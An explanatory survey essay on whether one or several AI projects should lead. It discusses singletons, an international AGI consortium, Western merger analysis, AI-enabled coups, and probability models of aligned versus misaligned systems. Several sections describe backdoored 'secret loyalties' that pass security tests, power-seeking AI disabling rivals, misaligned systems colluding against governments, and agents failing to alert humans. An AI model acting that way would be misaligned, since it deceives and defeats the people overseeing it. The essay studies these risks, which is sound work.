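Agents from rival owners may cooperate almost as well as copies of a single model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models on shared tasks. The mixed teams averaged 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than uniform teams of the same models, but usually did better on the basic tasks. Five of the six scored within 0.8 points of the uniform teams overall. A country may therefore be able to get most of the benefit of coordination between agents without a dominant AI system.

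A dominant system could make bargaining quicker, since copies of one model can predict each other's choices. But if its agents represent both a landlord and a tenant, the system's owner could favour one side in thousands of contracts at once, and neither party would have an independent agent to check the terms.

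## Arguments about the long run: one leading AI project or several

The leading AI developers are close in capability today, and governments can still fine them, sue them or refuse to buy from them. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything, might change that. The result would be unipolar if one actor held decisive AI power and multipolar if several held comparable power. Nobody can observe either outcome yet, so the debate depends on premises that people have to judge one at a time.

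In October 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told his staff about three possible endgames for AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes them, based on an article in The Information. In the first, an international body inspects every leading developer, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the second, the developers channel their research through one international consortium, which supplies models to participating countries. In the third, one company's AI improves itself until the company can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman favours the first and called the third "terrible", but he also said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

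### What a singleton could do

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as having the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and the power to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A company that owns a dominant AI system might have neither power, since a government could still break it up.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. A singleton could even form without a central authority, if everyone adopted a moral code that required them to favour others who followed it. Any of these arrangements could solve coordination problems that independent states may be unable to.

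An arms race is the clearest example of a problem a singleton could solve. Teams in the race model gain by secretly breaking a safety agreement, but a singleton could inspect every team and punish violations, and no team could refuse. Bostrom adds longer-term problems, such as a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources. A singleton set up early, on fair terms, could also stop one state from using a technological lead to exploit everyone else.

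The main drawback of a singleton is that the whole world depends on it turning out well. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries overtake it, some of its people leave, and the success of its neighbours encourages reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance could make its rule permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but that protection would last only as long as the singleton stayed good.

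Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. His main evidence is that people have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak evidence for the last step to a singleton, which has never happened, and the number of independent states has grown greatly since 1945.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) explains that expecting a singleton can start a race. If the first superintelligence will take control permanently, and its initial values will shape everything afterwards, then anyone who trusts their own values has a reason to build it first. They will want to compromise on safety only as much as they must to win, but they have to guess how much that is because they can't see how close their rivals are.

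### An international project with divided control

The philosopher Will MacAskill sets out a more limited kind of monopoly in *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. A coalition of democracies would jointly build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. They would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s.

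The monopoly is meant to gain time for safety research. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI is speeding up its own development. By then the project could use AI systems to do safety research, so each extra month would produce far more of it than a month does now.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the eight other founding members would own 15% between them. Those eight are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

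Votes are proportional to ownership, so the United States, with 52%, could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whose instructions it may follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two thirds of the votes, so it would need nearly all of the other founders' votes or some from later members. Any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, however little they owned, because the remaining five would be less than two thirds of the founders.

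Requiring the founders' consent is probably the smaller countries' best protection, but MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes instead. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought almost all of the 23% of shares open to them, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States alone would have two thirds of the votes.

MacAskill also suggests that the project encrypt the finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and give each founding member a part. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which can be pictured as a line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one member alone learns nothing about the secret, but any two members can draw the line and find it. With a more complex curve,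 the project could require any six of the nine founders to cooperate.

This protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model. MacAskill therefore adds physical controls. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. He suspects the United States would refuse this, and offers a milder version in which each founder can destroy only its own share of the chips.

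MacAskill thinks the United States would join partly to share the cost and to secure its supply of chips. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to start a rival project, as several European countries did with Airbus. These threats seem far-fetched now, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to gain complete control of AGI.

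MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project, a UN-led one or regulated private companies. He concedes that it would give most of the world's people little say, and he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, which would make the power to pause less valuable. He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve the alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons.

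### Merging the Western developers

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers what would change under a simpler monopoly, in which Western developers merged into a single project that worked closely with the American government.

| What might change | Likely effect of a merger | Why the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | Regulation could also slow separate developers, and rivals sometimes compete on safety |
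| Racing with China | Unclear | The American lead might grow, but China might merge its own developers |
| Theft of models | Unclear | One project has fewer systems to protect but is a more tempting target |
| Concentration of power | More | Rules could limit the project and make it share its models |

The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China depends on how the merger changes the American lead, because a country that is far ahead is freer to slow down at a dangerous moment. Suppose American developers would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30. If a merger brings the American date forward to 18 months, the lead grows from six months to twelve. But if China responds with its own merger and reaches AGI in 22 months, the lead shrinks to four. The merged American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified it as a way to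 beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a long lead.

Some security weak points increase with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, and others increase with total size, such as staff and buildings. A very large project could therefore have more weak points than several small ones. It would have more money and government help to protect itself, but China would also try harder to steal from it.

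Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. They argue that a company with rivals has to sell its best models to stay in business, whereas a monopoly shares them only as long as a rule requires it, and a powerful enough monopoly could ignore the rule. Outsiders would have worse AI than the project and fewer experts able and motivated to expose misconduct. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

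They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure and say that nobody should be very confident of the opposite. Their verdict depends heavily on the risk that AI escapes human control, which they put below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still favour a merger, provided it actually reduced racing.

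They also reject the argument that a merger is inevitable. Training costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Regulators could also keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead, for example by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

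In their view, how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. As a compromise, a central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then pass slightly weaker models to private companies to adapt and sell. Users could choose between companies, but every product would inherit the shared model's flaws.

### AI-enabled coups

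Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why concentrated control of AI might be more dangerous than earlier kinds of concentrated power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI could do their jobs, so someone who controlled it might need almost no supporters. They identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone.
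- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that a military robot passes every security test and later takes part in a coup.
- A few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

A chief executive could also pass a secret loyalty from one generation of AI to the next by telling the company's AI workforce to build it into new models.

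Political scientists have long observed that autocrats choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier on how AI might free autocrats from this choice by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them. It opens with a fable about a robot king who merges with his whole kingdom so that nobody can betray him, but whose own dreams then plot against him. Gunitsky doubts that either approach would go as smoothly as dictators hope.

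Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This should work well against secret loyalties, because a plotter inside one company could corrupt only that company's models, and the other suppliers' systems could still resist or raise the alarm. It should work less well against a head of state, who is the customer and needs only one willing supplier, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused its terms.

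*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, adds two objections to a single project. An organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people, who would compete to run it, and rival states might attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would be too late. The essay also asserts, without data, that centralised rule has historically come with totalitarianism and severe abuses. This fits what is known about autocracies, but it is less clear that it applies to a project that nine democracies run together.

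### When a lead of a few months becomes decisive

A unipolar outcome could also happen without a merger, if one company pulled far ahead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Such a gap matters little while progress is steady. If AI capability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead is about 19% ahead. But if AI speeds up its own development until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable as its rivals'.

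If one company gained a large enough lead, its own AI might be the only AI strong enough to defend against its models. The army and the police would then depend on that company, and if its models obeyed the chief executive rather than the law, the government would in effect be full of agents loyal to someone else. The company could also refuse to sell its best models and use them to develop its own weapons.

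Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time for safety. She is more interested in two other rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. Both would need outside inspectors. The first rule would reduce a company's private advantage without slowing it down, though it would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who could pay.

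The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model when a lead becomes decisive. They imagine a power-seeking AI that tries to disable every rival as soon as it can. Call the time it needs to prepare an attack A, the time a second system needs to prepare a defence D, and the delay between the two systems' starts L. The first system ends up alone if

A < L + D

Suppose one AI system needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a second needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second starts 60 days after the first, its defence will be ready on day 70, 40 days after the attack. If it starts 15 days after the first, its defence will be ready on day 25, before the attack, and both systems will survive.

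In the model, the attacker has the advantage because the defender starts late and has to catch up. Attackers may have a further advantage when both sides make little effort. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. But a defender who fixes 95 of the flaws stops 95% of such attacks. More developers would tend to shorten the delay between the first system and the second, so competition now makes a multipolar outcome more likely later.

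In this model, how fast each new system develops makes no difference, because it delays both equally. Cotra's argument suggests that speed does matter. If faster progress cuts the time an attack takes from 30 days to three, a 15-day delay becomes decisive.

In Forethought's newsletter that November, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written under the user name nonplus, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from this source at about 12%. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the ranges around it are wide.

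Most of the total risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra describes the case in which the government can't stop the company. The two views differ mainly on whether a government would still be strong enough to act by the time it noticed.

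If heads of government are the greater danger, having several companies offers only partial protection. An elected leader who wanted to seize power would need help from just one leading company, though its rivals would have a strong reason to object and perhaps some ability to resist. Against a foreign autocracy, the number of Western companies matters mainly because it affects how long a lead the West has.

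Many experts expect AI companies to gain power relative to governments. In a 2026 survey of about 350 experts by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, almost 70% expected the leading AI developers to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Leverage can mean much less than overpowering a state. The experts also worried about regulatory capture, which companies can achieve through lobbying alone.

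### How several powers could fail

Several AI powers could cause a disaster that none of them wanted. In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which companies adopt AI systems that do the work of managers. Firms that keep human managers are slower and lose business, so almost every firm automates. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, too fast for people to follow, and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one firm would not help, because another would take over its business.

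*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create, and that this need disappears as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. People could still vote, but they would have few other forms of influence.

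People might use the state to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so each loss would make the next harder to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans permanently losing influence, without any coup or rebellion by AI.

Competition drives this process, since anyone who resists replacing people with AI loses out to someone who doesn't. A single project could in principle stop it. But the deeper cause is that institutions would no longer need people, and the owner of a single project would need them least. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that competition will protect people than to prefer a monopoly.

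*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how failure could also happen faster. It assumes that AI obeys its owners and that many owners have AI that can improve itself. Each owner could attack the others or leave them alone. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because whoever attacks first, after secretly building up strength, will probably win. Even owners who want peace may attack because they fear that someone else will.

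The danger grows quickly with the number of owners. If each has a 2% chance of launching an attack in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack that year is 6% with three owners, 33% with 20 and 87% with 100. According to the essay, the first groups are likely to foresee this and stop others from getting the technology, even at considerable risk, which would lead back towards a single power.

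*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that coordination failures and the spread of dangerous technology are real risks, but suggests that AI could reduce coordination failures. AI agents could find partners and negotiate deals with little effort. If they could also read one another's code, each side could check in advance that the other would keep its promise. This might work for a trade agreement, but it seems much less promising for preventing a secret attack, since an owner could show inspectors one AI and hide another.

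*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead. If one state seemed about to gain decisive AI power, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They warn that a government crash programme to build superintelligence would invite such sabotage.

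Deterrence would require at least two states able to attack each other's data centres, but each state could have one AI developer or ten. States would also have to notice a rival's breakthrough early enough to act, which is difficult if the breakthrough is in software. A state that feared acting too late might strike too soon. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the same threat of attack as a reason against a single project. Hadshar and Davidson note that merging Western AI projects might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

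### One good system or one bad one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that several superintelligences are safer than one. In it, each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, here meaning that it shares humanity's values. People would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome with a single superintelligence, but in a large population about 10% would be aligned. People could also ally with some of the others, as small countries do with large ones.

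If each of five AI systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five are is 0.001% (0.1⁵). A good outcome is therefore about four times as likely with five systems as with one if a single aligned system is enough to protect people, but 10,000 times less likely if a single misaligned system is enough to destroy them.

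The table also includes a middle case, in which most of the systems have to be aligned.

| Chance that each system is aligned | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

If people are safe only when most AI systems are aligned, five systems are safer than one only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. Someone who expects most AI systems to be misaligned should therefore want several only if one or two aligned systems could hold off the rest.

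If there are several AI systems, one good one might be enough to prevent a catastrophe if it could warn people, find weaknesses in the others or defend against them. A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that people who couldn't defeat a superintelligence themselves might still be able to decide a conflict between two. But the good system would have to act, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. If attack is much easier than defence, a single bad system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered disease that no other system could stop in time.

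Misaligned systems might also work together. Cotra expects developers to train most AI in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese armed forces both came to rely on misaligned AI, the two systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. An aligned minority of systems could not then play its opponents off against one another.

Similar training also undermines the assumption that the systems are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five systems turn out the same way, because they share a flaw or a successful method, and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned falls from 41% to 25%, and the chance that all are aligned rises from 0.001% to 5%. If all five always turned out the same way, both figures would be 10%, and five systems would be no better or worse than one. Competing models already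 make many of the same mistakes, so full independence seems unlikely. However, shared mistakes on test questions don't prove that models would share a flaw in their goals.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a war between superintelligences could kill people as bystanders. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned system out of five is enough to protect people unless there is such a war, then five independent systems are safer than one as long as the chance of war is below about 76%. With the partly shared outcomes in the previous example, the limit is about 61%. These limits are high because a single system would probably be misaligned. If each system had a 90% chance of being aligned, five would be safer only if the chance of war were below about 10%.

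### What researchers could test

Some of the premises can be tested now. Researchers could check whether alignment failures are independent by giving models from several companies the same tests for deception or sabotage and counting how often they fail in the same situations. They could also study how easily a secret loyalty escapes notice by having one team train it into a model and another try to find it. The second team's success rate would show how much protection an audit offers, at least for today's models.

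Researchers can also measure how long the next developer takes to match the leading one, how long attackers take to exploit a newly discovered software flaw, and how long defenders take to repair it. These correspond roughly to the delay, attack time and defence time in the polarity model. The measurements might not hold for far more capable AI, but a growing lead, or attack times that fell faster than repair times, would make a unipolar outcome more likely.

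How China would respond to a Western merger is also a factual question, but nobody can test it without carrying out the merger. The 10% in the thought experiment is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and the 23% estimate depends on one person's judgment of how politicians and companies would behave in conditions that have never existed. Better evidence could narrow such estimates, but an event that happens at most once can hardly show that one of them was wrong.

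Other premises are judgments about value. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether a stable world dictatorship is worse than a high risk of war, how much freedom to give up for a lower risk of extinction, or how many different values should shape the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that concentrated power would probably leave fewer value systems among the people in charge, which has both drawbacks and benefits. A society could lose moral trade, in which groups with different values each give way on what matters less to them. If one group cared most about preserving wilderness and another about making art, each could get most of what it wanted. A single group in control would have nobody to trade with, though people who thought its values were right might not see that as a loss.
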